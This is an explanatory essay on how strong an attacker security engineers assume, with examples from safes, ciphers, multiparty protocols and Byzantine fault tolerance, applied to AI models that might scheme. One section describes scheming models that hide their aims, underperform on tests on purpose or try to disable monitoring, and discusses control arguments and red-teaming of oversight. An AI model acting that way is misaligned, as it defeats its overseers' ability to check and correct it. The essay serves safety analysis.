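# How strong an adversary to assume: security engineering practice and the case of scheming AI models

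## What does it mean to choose an adversary's strength?

In security engineering, an adversary model is a written statement of what an attacker can do, knows, has access to and wants. No lock, cipher or guard stops everybody, so calling a system secure has no definite meaning until someone specifies the attacker. Cryptographers, nuclear regulators, product certifiers and managers of insider-risk programmes have made different decisions about how strong an attacker to assume. AI developers now face the same decision, but one of the attackers they have to consider is the AI model they have built.

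Each class of burglary-resistant safe in effect describes a burglar by the tools and time available to him. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing company, assigns the classes, and *Department of Defense Physical Security Equipment Guide* (Elkins and Farrar, 2000) lists what they mean. The door of a TL-15 safe must hold for 15 minutes against common hand tools, picks, portable power tools, drills up to half an inch across and devices that apply pressure. TL-30 doubles the time and adds power saws and cutting wheels. Higher classes add cutting torches, and the top class allows the attackers an hour and nitroglycerine. US Defense Department rules use the classes to limit how much money a safe may hold. A TL-15 safe may hold up to $50,000, and larger sums require a class that tests for longer or includes torches.

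The rating also depends on assumptions about the burglar's access and preparation. A TL-15 rating covers only the door and the side it hangs on, so it doesn't apply to a burglar who can reach the back of the safe. But UL gives its testers advantages that few real burglars have. According to *UL Rated Safes*, a seller's guide from American Security Safes, they get the drawings and engineering specifications and about twenty minutes to plan.

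A single scale of toughness, like the classes used for safes, cannot cover attackers who want different things. The General Services Administration, which approves filing cabinets for classified papers at US agencies, rates the same cabinet against several kinds of entry. A "Class 5" cabinet must resist forced entry with hand tools for 10 man-minutes (one person working for ten minutes, or two for five). It must resist covert entry, which the daily users would miss but an expert could detect, for 30 man-minutes, and surreptitious entry, which leaves nothing for even a qualified inspector to find, for 20 man-hours. The cabinet must therefore hold out 120 times as long against an intruder who needs to leave no trace as against one who doesn't care. Elkins and Farrar add that burglary-resistant safes, even those that withstand explosives, are not allowed to hold classified material. They give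 no reason, but a likely one is that a spy needs the break-in to stay undiscovered, while a thief doesn't mind if the owner finds out the next morning.

### The five parts of an adversary model

An adversary model has five parts. Capability is what the attacker can do, given their skill, tools, money and time. Knowledge is what they know about the target before they start. Access is where they start from and what they can touch, such as the back of the safe. Number and coordination cover how many attackers there are and whether they act together. Intent is what they want and what they will risk to get it.

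Security writers define an adversary's strength in different ways, depending on what they protect. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, Rescorla and Korver (2003) advise the engineers who write internet standards, and they define attackers mostly by access and hardly at all by skill. They assume an attacker who can read, delete, alter or forge any message on the network but has not compromised the computers at either end. They also describe attackers with less access. Someone who can only read traffic can still steal a password in transit, and someone who can send forged messages but never sees the replies can mount a different set of attacks.

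In *Cyber Threat Metrics*, Mateski, Trevino and colleagues (2012) at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, found that analysts described attackers as hackers, nation states or malicious insiders. These labels carried preconceptions about motive and resources and obscured what the attacker could do. They prefer a matrix of eight threat levels based on two families of attributes. Willingness consists of intensity, stealth and the time an attacker will commit. Resources consist of technical personnel, knowledge and access. They treat money as a multiplier rather than a separate attribute, because it can buy knowledge or access and can also reduce an attacker's stealth when outsiders become involved.

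Their matrix rests on the assumption that the parts increase and decrease together. On that assumption, a group with more technical staff will also have more knowledge, access and determination. One person or a few people will not have deep knowledge, because they cannot run a research programme, or high intensity, because they are unlikely to sacrifice themselves. These generalisations are sensible enough for human groups but apply poorly to an AI model. A single running copy can hold expert knowledge of many fields, and the number of copies depends on how much computing power someone pays for. Anyone who writes an adversary model for an AI system therefore has to set each of the five parts separately.

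### Scoring capability, intent and targeting separately

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a widely applicable method for doing roughly this. Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) has separate scales for an adversary's capability, intent and targeting (how narrowly and persistently it picks its victims). Each scale runs from very low to very high, with optional scores from 0 to 100.

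| Level | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Very limited skill, resources and openings | Disrupt or deface; indifferent to detection | Perhaps no particular target |
| Low | Limited skill, resources and openings | Obtain sensitive information or disrupt; indifferent to detection | A class of valuable organisations, with easy targets preferred |
| Moderate | Enough for several successful attacks | Gain a foothold to take or change specific information; wants to stay hidden | Particular valuable organisations, studied from public sources |
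| High | Sophisticated; several coordinated attacks | Impede a core function, now or later; very anxious to stay hidden | A particular organisation and its key staff, studied by reconnaissance |
| Very high | Very sophisticated; creates its own openings and attacks continuously | Cripple or destroy a core function; hides only as far as the goal requires | The same, extended to suppliers and partner organisations |

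Separate scales allow for mixed profiles. Mateski and colleagues saw this advantage in a MITRE Corporation method that uses the same three headings. It can describe an adversary with high capability but low intent and low targeting, which their own eight levels cannot. That profile matters for AI because a single score for strength could rate a very able model with no inclination to do harm the same as a clumsy model bent on doing it, although the two pose different problems. NIST bases the likelihood of an attack on all three ratings but supplies no formula for combining them, so each organisation has to choose its own.

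The intent scale measures both the harm an adversary seeks and its concern about detection. The harm increases with every level, while the concern is absent at the lowest level, strongest at the second-highest, and secondary to the goal at the highest. For the filing cabinet, that concern made a difference of a factor of 120. An assessor who writes only "intent: high" leaves out whether the attacker would act openly.

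The ratings also change once a defence is in place. Adversaries who perceive safeguards may respond by waiting, moving to a less protected target, adding resources or changing their method of attack, which NIST calls threat shifting. The more sophisticated ones tend to look for the path of least resistance. A defender who scores an attacker's past behaviour and builds against exactly that behaviour is assuming that the attacker won't adapt to the defence.

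### Two ways to get it wrong

If defenders assume too weak an attacker, they fail to prevent harm that a better model would have led them to prevent. Rescorla and Korver observed in 2003 that many credit card payments still crossed the internet unencrypted, despite widely available encryption, and that several common protocols sent passwords in the clear. Such practices are safe only on a network where nobody is listening. Barnes, writing for the Internet Architecture Board, later started with an idealised attacker who only eavesdrops, though across the whole internet, and then expanded the attacker's assumed capabilities based on attacks that had come to light. Models can also go out of date without anyone being careless. Elkins and Farrar recount how combination locks built to one military specification protected American secrets for more than thirty years, until advances in technology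 made them vulnerable. The government then wrote a stricter specification and began replacing locks already in use.

A designer can also assume too strong an attacker, and the simplest cost is money. Class 5 and Class 6 cabinets have identical ratings against covert and surreptitious entry, lock manipulation and radiological attack, but Class 5 adds ten man-minutes of resistance to forced entry. A two-drawer Class 5 cabinet weighs up to 850 pounds, compared with up to 365 for its Class 6 equivalent. An office that has guards against forced entry and worries only about quiet intruders gains little from the extra steel.

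Protection also gets in the way of the people it serves. Some vault doors come with a day gate, a lighter barrier that controls entry during working hours so that staff don't have to lock and unlock the main door each time they go in. The vault's owner accepts this weaker barrier while people are present. If the owner assumed the same attacker during the day as at night, the vault would be safer but much less useful.

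Assuming too strong an adversary also makes the assessment less useful, because if every design fails, the result gives no reason to choose one over another. Rescorla and Korver point out that a sufficiently dedicated and resourceful attacker can defeat nearly every security system, so they want a threat model (their term for an adversary model) to state explicitly which threats it excludes as well as which it includes. Their own model excludes the case where an attacker already controls one of the communicating computers, because protection is then extraordinarily difficult, although they note that a good protocol can still limit the damage.

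Underestimating an adversary is easier to notice than overestimating one. Underestimation tends to lead to an incident sooner or later, while overestimation leads to expense and delay, and nothing happens that would prove the expense unnecessary. NIST leaves the choice open, allowing assumptions anywhere between worst-case and best-case projections provided that the organisation states them. It adds that an organisation with little specific or credible information behind its assumptions may tolerate less risk as a result, which is a modest argument for assuming a stronger adversary when the organisation knows very little about its attackers.

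### When the possible attacker is an AI model

Very little is known about the intent of AI models. The field uses the term misalignment when a model's goals or behaviour depart from what its developer or user intended. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, a memorandum from the evaluation group Apollo Research, note that this can happen by accident, for instance when developers specify a goal imperfectly. It can also be deliberate, as when an insider or a state-backed group corrupts a model. A model may also match its developer's intentions but conflict with its user's, or the reverse.

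A scheming model is a misaligned model that hides its aims or abilities from its overseers to pursue those aims. It might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities or try to disable the software that monitors it. Pistillo and Stix report that by late 2025 researchers had observed scheming in controlled settings where they had given the model a misaligned goal, and had preliminary evidence of it where they had not given it one.

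A red team is a group of people or systems assigned to act as the attacker in a test. Pistillo and Stix recommend that AI red teams probe the model's capacity to evade oversight and its propensity to do so, meaning how often it tends to. They also recommend attacking the safeguards around the model, as a misaligned model might. The results can feed into a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some safety cases rely on a control argument, which holds that the safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model were trying to cause it. A control argument therefore needs an adversary model that states how skilled the model is assumed to be, what it knows about the safeguards, and how many copies work together. Without these details, readers can't tell how strong an adversary the safeguards are supposed to withstand.

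Pistillo and Stix doubt that a test of a model's intentions can replace the assumption, because they knew of no evaluation that can positively guarantee that a model tends to behave as its developers or users intend. Evaluations can show that a model does not behave as intended, so they compare them to a background check, in which the examiner looks for marks against the candidate. A clean result is useful, but it cannot certify good intentions, especially when the model may know it is being tested.

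Before choosing an adversary's strength, an assessor has to decide what sort of hazard a model is, which can be difficult. NIST reserves its three adversary scales for threats that seek to exploit an organisation. It rates human errors, equipment failures and natural disasters on a single scale for the range of their effects, with no entry for intent. A model that deletes a database belongs with the accidents if it did so through a misunderstanding, but with the adversaries if it did so to remove evidence, and the two events may look much alike from the outside.

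An AI developer is better placed than a bank on the other parts of the adversary model, because a bank cannot decide how many burglars will come or what they will carry. The developer decides which tools and files the model can reach, how many copies run and whether they can communicate, and it has some influence over what the model learns about the safeguards. It can also test the model's capability directly, although a model that underperforms on purpose would make the results unreliable. Other fields already deal with parts of this problem. Nuclear regulators define the attacker to assume in an official description, the design basis threat, and insider-risk programmes deal with people with authorised access and uncertain loyalty. The question for AI is how far these solutions apply when nobody can determine a model's aims with confidence, and which parts of the adversary model developers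 should assume and which they should measure.

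## Why do cryptographers assume an attacker who knows the whole system?

Cryptographers assume an attacker who knows the entire design, picks the best available strategy and often has more access than a real intruder would get. The attacker has limited computing power and lacks only the key, the secret value that determines how a cipher scrambles a message.

The assumption that an attacker knows the whole system began as advice to the French army. In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "system" he meant the tables, code dictionaries and devices, not the key.

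His conclusion didn't depend on suspecting anyone of treason. If many officers carry a secret system, the enemy may capture it in any engagement where one of them fights. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida. Secrecy also made a cipher less useful, because an army that had to protect its code dictionary could hardly issue it to anyone below the commanders-in-chief. Designs still leak through capture and theft, and the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* adds reverse engineering, which means working out a design by taking the product apart.

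A key is also easier to replace than a design. Correspondents who lose a key can agree on another, but an army that loses a secret design has to invent, test and distribute a new one. Kerckhoffs's third requirement includes the freedom to change the key at will, a clause that Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think people often forget when they quote the second requirement. Kerckhoffs called this freedom an essential feature but a deceptive advantage, because nobody could count on changing keys amid the upheavals of a long campaign.

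Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the principle a mathematical assumption. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, which drew on his confidential 1946 report, assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He admitted that real codebreakers often don't know it, but the assumption was pessimistic and therefore safe. It was also realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to find the system out. And it specified exactly what the opponent knows.

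That line matters because the value of a secret design is hard to measure. Suppose an interceptor can't tell which of three types of cipher produced a message. Shannon treats the choice of type as part of the key. If the three are equally likely, hiding the type triples the number of possibilities, which is equivalent to adding about 1.6 bits to the key (each bit, or binary digit, doubles the number of possible keys). An entirely new design may also slow an attacker down, but the designer can't say by how much, because nobody knows how likely the enemy is to think of it.

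Secrecy can also hide a design's faults from its owners. Kerckhoffs recounts that an enciphered dispatch reached the French war ministry while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try reading it without the key, and the officer succeeded within hours. Kerckhoffs wanted military schools to teach both the army's cipher and how to break ciphers. Modern courses give much the same reason for publishing algorithms. *Data Protection and Security*, a course at the Turkish university METU, warns that a small mistake can weaken an algorithm, so open evaluation is better.

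### Security as a game

Modern cryptographers write the adversary model into the definition of security itself, usually as a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds the key. One standard game for public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a private key can decrypt, covers what cryptographers call a chosen-ciphertext attack:

1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
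2. The attacker submits any ciphertexts (encrypted messages) they like, and the challenger decrypts them.
3. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length. The challenger tosses a coin, encrypts one of the two and hands over the result.
4. The attacker may ask for further decryptions, but not of that one ciphertext.
5. The attacker guesses which message the challenger encrypted.

An attacker who tosses a coin is right half the time. The attacker's advantage is the distance between their chance of being right and one half:

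Advantage = | Pr[correct guess] − 1/2 |

The game lets the attacker decrypt any ciphertext except the one it is being tested on, because a real attacker can send forged ciphertexts to a server and learn something from how it responds, and the designer can't foresee how much. To win, the attacker only has to tell which of two known messages was encrypted. Anyone who could recover a whole message could also do this, so a scheme that prevents it also prevents the recovery of whole messages.

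In the concrete form of the definition, a scheme is (t, ε)-secure if every attacker who runs for time at most t has an advantage of at most ε. A full statement also limits how many decryptions the attacker may request. As a rough illustration, if an attacker can do no better than guess a random 128-bit key, the chance of having found it after 2^80 guesses is 2^80/2^128, or 2^−48, about one in 280 trillion.

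The word "every" makes the attacker's strategy worst-case. The designer fixes the scheme first, and the attacker may then be any procedure that fits within t, including one adapted to that scheme or one that nobody has invented yet. Nobody can test every attacker, so cryptographers usually prove that anyone who wins the game could use the same method to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. The proof therefore establishes security only if the problem is in fact hard.

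Cryptographers assume a limit on the attacker's computing power because very few practical ciphers would survive without one. Shannon studied an enemy with unlimited time and manpower and found that perfect secrecy, where the enemy learns nothing new from an intercepted message, is possible. But it requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so people who communicate constantly must also constantly produce and deliver new key material. If a cipher only swaps each letter for another, about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough to leave one sensible solution. An unlimited attacker could also solve most practical ciphers, which protect messages by making the solution laborious to find.

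Cryptographers assume the worst about two of the five parts of an adversary model, the attacker's knowledge and strategy. They define the attacker's access explicitly and generously, and limit its capability to a certain amount of computation. The only intent they assume is that the attacker wants to win, though they have separate models for parties who cheat only when they are unlikely to get caught.

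### How large a budget to assume

In the 1990s, cryptographers derived the limit on an attacker's computation from what attackers could afford. US policy at the time generally limited exported mass-market encryption software to 40-bit keys. Two French graduate students broke one such key, in Netscape's software, in a few days on their school's idle computers. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) asked how long a key would have to be to stop a well-funded attacker. For symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, they estimated how long each class of attacker would take, on average, to find a key by trying one after another.

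| Attacker | Budget | Equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | Length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | Tiny | Spare computer time | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Hacker | $400 | One programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | Programmable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
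| Big company | $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

The 56-bit column describes the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's cipher since the 1970s and perhaps the most widely used in the world at the time. A $300 million machine built from custom chips could recover DES keys for about $38 each if it ran continuously for three years. Few single targets would justify building the machine, but a cipher used so widely might. An ordinary firm therefore couldn't rely on being too unimportant to attack, because the big targets would already have justified the machine's cost.

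Blaze and colleagues chose the intelligence agency as their attacker. Its machine would take about 70 days to recover a 75-bit key, at a cost of $19 million, so it could recover only five keys a year. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, an attacker gains about 14 bits in 20 years, so they recommended at least 90 bits for new systems.

This method depends on knowing who the attackers are and what they can spend. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* rejects it, arguing that attackers are very difficult to identify and their power is even harder to gauge. It instead assumes that DES was secure enough for commerce until 1982 and extrapolates from the effort needed to break it then. This avoids guessing at secret budgets but requires a judgement about what was secure enough in 1982.

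NIST now grades algorithms by the work an attack would take, without naming an attacker. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, an online compilation, lists the current strengths as 112, 128, 192 and 256 bits. A strength of 128 bits means the best known attack takes about as much work as trying every 128-bit key. The symmetric cipher AES reaches that strength with a 128-bit key. RSA, an older public-key system, needs a 3,072-bit key because attackers have much better methods against it than trying every key.

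AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025) gives time frames from NIST's key-management guidance, which allow 112-bit strength for new protection through 2030 and require at least 128 bits after that. Barker and Barker (2025) removed these dates from their draft revision of the guidance and referred readers to a separate document. Key length alone no longer determines whether RSA and elliptic-curve systems, the two common public-key families, are secure, because a large quantum computer could break both. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing them. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that the plan deprecates both at every approved size after 2030.

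A calculation shows why 128 bits ended most arguments about budgets for symmetric keys. Take an attacker who makes 10^18 guesses a second, more than 300 times the rate of the intelligence agency in 1996. Searching the whole space of 56-bit keys takes

2^56 / 10^18 ≈ 0.07 seconds,

while the space of 128-bit keys takes

2^128 / 10^18 ≈ 3.4 × 10^20 seconds ≈ 10^13 years.

A machine that could search a 75-bit key space in about ten and a half hours would need 39 years for a 90-bit one. A thousand such machines would need only two weeks, so anyone relying on a 90-bit key has to consider how many machines the attacker owns. At 128 bits, a million machines would still need about ten million years, so an analyst could be wrong about the attacker's budget by a factor of a million and reach the same decision.

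### Safety margins and the lattice results of 2026

These calculations assume that the attacker has no shortcut. Blaze and colleagues made the same assumption but added that cryptographers consider it rash, because nobody can examine a cipher and be certain that it has no shortcut. They wrote that many cryptographers would recommend keys at least twice as long as those needed to resist brute force alone. The extra length is a safety margin in case somebody later discovers a mathematical shortcut.

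In July 2026, a discovery of this kind used up a large part of the margin of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find a better attack on the scheme. According to Anthropic's estimates, reported by The Hacker News (2026), the expected work to attack the smallest version fell from 2^64 to 2^38, about 275 billion steps, which is well within reach of ordinary computers. For the middle version it fell from 2^150 to 2^108 gate operations, and for the largest from 2^288 to 2^182. Attacking the middle version became more than four trillion times easier but remained impractical, since 2^108 gate operations would take about ten million years at 10^18 a second.

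The results Anthropic published on 30 November concerned more widely used systems. Lattice cryptography relies on certain problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions being hard to solve. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices with extra algebraic structure that makes them more efficient. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this kind of structure. For a lattice with a fixed number of components, each of size n, the algorithm runs in time n^O(log n). This running time is called quasi-polynomial, and it grows far more slowly than the exponential time that designers want an attack to take.

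This formula describes what happens as n becomes very large, and it omits constants that dominate at practical sizes. At n = 256, the size in both standards, n^(log₂ n) is only 2^64, but a constant of 20 in the exponent would make it 2^1280. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of the standards. Earlier attacks need far fewer operations, and those are already far beyond practical reach. The new algorithm gains most when n increases, but both standards keep n at 256 and reach their higher security levels by adding components.

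The standards therefore kept their margin against every published attack, but the reasons for trusting it became weaker. CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future and doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that Anthropic described itself as "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards, but it urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography and called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections to account for what AI can now do as an analytic tool.

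Otto linked the lattice papers to an advisory that the US National Security Agency had published the day before NIST's statement. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI later said that the discoveries behind the advisory were separate weaknesses. As of 5 December, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in use.

CIRG advised users to continue the transition, since far smaller quantum computers than the new attack requires could break the older systems. It also recommended the highest security level that each application can support. The longer keys protect against gradual improvements in attacks, but they help much less if a whole family of mathematical problems turns out to be easy. To prepare for that, CIRG recommended hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and systems whose owners can replace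 a scheme quickly. Kerckhoffs wanted correspondents to be able to change their key at will, and CIRG's last recommendation applies the same idea to the algorithm.

The episode also shows a gap in how cryptographers bound the attacker. The definition covers every procedure that runs within time t, but designers choose key lengths based on the best published attack. An attacker with a better idea and a modest computer may do more damage than one with a huge computer and the standard methods. AI models are now finding such ideas, so a limit on operations per second leaves out an important part of an attacker's capability.

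### What a longer key costs and what it cannot protect

Cryptographers can assume the attacker is an intelligence agency because protecting against one takes little more effort than protecting against a hacker. Blaze and colleagues observed that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key. The 88 extra bits multiply the attacker's search by about 3 × 10^26. There is therefore rarely any reason to match the strength of a cipher to the sensitivity of the message. Blaze and colleagues advised encrypting all information as strongly as the most sensitive part requires, which also means the designer doesn't have to decide which messages a spy would want.

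Even in cryptography, this holds mainly for symmetric keys chosen before the system is built. Lattices without the extra structure may offer an attacker fewer openings, but CIRG acknowledges that they are less efficient. Replacing cryptography already in use is harder still, because owners have to find every place that relies on it, including equipment they can't update. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, an analysis for the security firm Trail of Bits, advised users of the lattice standards to change nothing for now. He judged the risk of a mistake while rushing to replace keys or ciphers to be a greater danger to confidentiality than the new attack.

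Such mistakes lie outside the security game. In the game, the challenger chooses the key at random, keeps it secret and reveals nothing except the permitted answers. A real program may fail at any of these. If a faulty random number generator can produce only a million different 128-bit keys, the attacker needs at most a million guesses. A device may also leak information about its key through the time or electrical power it uses. A thief who copies the key doesn't have to attack the cipher, just as the Spaniard who stole Suchet's cipher didn't have to solve it. Cryptographers can extend the game to cover some kinds of leakage, but somebody has to think of each kind first. The worst-case guarantee applies to the cipher, while the people and machines that handle the key need other kinds of protection, which provide less security for the effort.

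Adding one bit to a cryptographic key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the defender. Few other defences can be strengthened so easily. A stronger filing cabinet needs more steel, and guards must be paid for every hour they stand watch. Outside cryptography, defenders who assume the strongest possible attacker therefore usually have to decide how much protection they can afford. An AI developer who assumes a more capable scheming model has to pay for more monitoring and human review, or accept less useful work from the model. Kerckhoffs's assumption that the attacker knows the system may still suit such a developer, since a model could learn about its safeguards from documents or code.

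## How does security theory model intent and the number of attackers?

The attacker in an encryption game is a single outsider who loses nothing by trying. Many systems, however, have to work among participants who don't trust one another. For example, several employers may want to calculate the pay gap between men and women across all their staff without showing each other their payrolls. Secure multiparty computation, a branch of cryptography, provides protocols for doing this, but the designers of these protocols must make assumptions about what each participant wants and how many are dishonest.

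Cryptographers judge such a system against an ideal in which everyone hands their data to an incorruptible third party, who does the calculation and returns only the result. A protocol (the rules for exchanging messages) is secure if a dishonest participant can do no more harm through it than in the ideal case. Some harm is possible even in the ideal case, since an employer can lie to the third party about its payroll.

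### Four kinds of intent

A semi-honest participant follows every rule but studies the messages it receives for clues about other people's data. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) explains that assuming semi-honest participants suits only groups whose members essentially trust each other and worry about accidental leaks. A malicious participant may do anything, including sending false messages, conspiring with others or stopping halfway.

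Aumann and Lindell added the covert participant, who is willing to cheat but wants to avoid detection. They thought this described behaviour in much of business and politics. A rational participant, a type from game theory, breaks a rule whenever doing so brings a net benefit, and cares about detection only because it could reduce that benefit.

A protocol that withstands malicious participants also withstands covert and semi-honest ones, so a designer could always assume malice. This caution adds almost no overhead with encryption keys, but it can add a lot in joint computation. Keller (2020), in *MP-SPDZ*, measured how long it takes to multiply two lists of 100,000 numbers pair by pair and add up the products under different assumptions about the participants.

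| Assumed number of dishonest participants | Semi-honest | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | 0.08 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Half or more | 0.9 seconds | 67 seconds |

In Keller's tests, assuming malice made the computation take 5 times as long when most participants were honest and about 74 times as long when most might not be. The comparison is rough because Keller used different protocols, ran them all on one computer and left key generation out of the slowest figure. In *SoK*, De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) name overhead as one of two reasons why few organisations use these methods, and they find it especially high for protection against malicious participants.

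If half or more of the participants may be malicious, no protocol can guarantee that the honest ones always get a result. With two participants, for example, a malicious one can stop replying.

Protecting against covert participants takes much less work. Aumann and Lindell started from a two-party method in which one party encodes the calculation as a scrambled program, called a garbled circuit, and the other runs it. The scrambling prevents the second party from checking whether the circuit performs the agreed calculation. In their version, the builder sends two circuits. The other party picks one at random, makes the builder open it for inspection, and runs the one that stays closed. A builder who corrupts one circuit has a one in two chance of exposure. With ten circuits, nine of them opened, the chance rises to nine in ten. The two-circuit version takes twice the work and bandwidth of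 the semi-honest method.

### When does the risk of detection deter cheating?

Aumann and Lindell call the minimum chance of detecting cheating the deterrence factor. It applies to every participant, including one who doesn't mind being caught. They define it relative to how often someone successfully cheats, because a participant who cheats in one run out of a hundred can't be caught in more than one run out of a hundred, however good the checks are.

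Whether a given chance of detection stops anyone depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Suppose that, compared with behaving honestly, undetected cheating brings a gain of 10 and detection brings a loss of 90. If the chance of detection is p, then

Expected gain from cheating = (1 − p) × 10 − p × 90 = 10 − 100p

Cheating is worthwhile only while p, the chance of detection, is below 10%. In general, the threshold is G / (G + L), where G is the gain from cheating and L is the loss if caught. Two circuits give a 50% chance of detection, so they deter anyone who would lose more than they could gain. Ten circuits deter anyone whose gain is less than nine times the loss.

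The designer can calculate p from the protocol but has to guess G and L. If the cheat loses only 10 when caught, the threshold rises from 10% to 50%. If the loss is 90 but the secret is worth 1,000, the threshold is about 92%, and even ten circuits are too few. A participant with nothing to lose will cheat unless detection is certain. For an AI model, G and L would both be guesses about motives that nobody yet understands well.

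Deterrence also depends on whether a cheat who gets caught keeps the gain. Aumann and Lindell define three levels of covert security, and at the middle level a detected cheat may still learn everyone else's data. If the cheat keeps the gain G but still pays the penalty of 90, the expected gain is G − 90p. For a gain of 10, the threshold hardly changes, at about 11%. But for a gain of 100, cheating is profitable even when detection is certain. At the strictest level, a detected cheat learns nothing, so certain detection provides the same security as a protocol designed for malicious participants.

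Designers can also increase the penalty. *Calling Out Cheaters* describes a protocol that gives the honest party a certificate proving the offence to outsiders. A dishonest party cannot forge this certificate to frame someone innocent. The paper argues that fear of public humiliation or legal consequences makes even a small chance of detection enough to deter cheating. In the example above, raising the loss from 90 to 990 would lower the threshold to 1%. The argument applies only to participants with a reputation or legal standing to lose.

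Deterrence offers no protection once someone has cheated and escaped detection. *Robust Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* points out that if cheating is detected 90% of the time, the honest party has no guarantee in the other 10% and may lose both the privacy of its data and the correctness of the result. This may be acceptable in an online card game, where players can exclude a cheat from the next round, but deterrence is a poor basis for protecting something whose loss would be irreversible.

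### How many traitors can a group tolerate?

A designer who cannot rely on fear of exposure can instead assume that only a limited number of participants will misbehave. Computer scientists call a machine Byzantine if it may behave in any way, whether because it is broken or because an attacker controls it. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which generals surrounding a city must agree on whether to attack, but some are traitors who may tell different generals different things.

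Three generals cannot reliably coordinate if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders, so he has to attack in case the commander is loyal. Likewise, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who was ordered to retreat has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

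Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority, or retreats if there is none. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they have the same three reports and make the same decision.

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, give a general argument for n machines, of which up to f may be faulty, on a network like the internet where messages can arrive late:

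1. The f faulty machines may never reply, so the system must be able to proceed after n − f replies.
2. The silent machines may just be slow, in which case f of the replies could come from faulty machines.
3. That leaves n − 2f honest replies, which must outnumber the f faulty ones.

So n − 2f > f, which means n ≥ 3f + 1. Four, five or six machines tolerate one traitor, and seven tolerate two. Lamport and colleagues showed that unforgeable signatures remove this bound if messages arrive within a known time. Otherwise, the bound holds even with signatures.

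Lamport and colleagues expected protection against arbitrary failures to inherently require a lot of resources. The last round of their basic algorithm alone takes 6 messages for four generals and 120 for seven. Castro and Liskov later built a file service that ran only 3% slower than a standard one, although it needed at least four machines to tolerate a single fault. Their method keeps the service correct, but one faulty machine can still leak the data it holds.

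### When supposedly independent parts fail together

The bound gives the number of faulty machines a group can tolerate, but the designer still has to estimate how many there will be. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any given machine. If the takeovers are independent, the attacker gets two or more machines out of four about 0.06% of the time, and three or more out of seven about 0.003% of the time. But if the machines all run the same software, a method that works on one may work on all of them. In that case, the chance of losing the whole group is 1%, regardless of its size.

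Castro and Liskov assume that machines fail independently. When attackers are involved, they say, this requires each machine to have its own version of the service and its own operating system, password and administrator. One way to get different versions is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification. Engineers also use it without any attacker in mind, running several versions at once and taking the majority answer. The benefit depends on the teams making different mistakes.

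Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a program that earlier researchers had tested on several million cases.

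Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases. The universities' different teaching didn't help much, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities.

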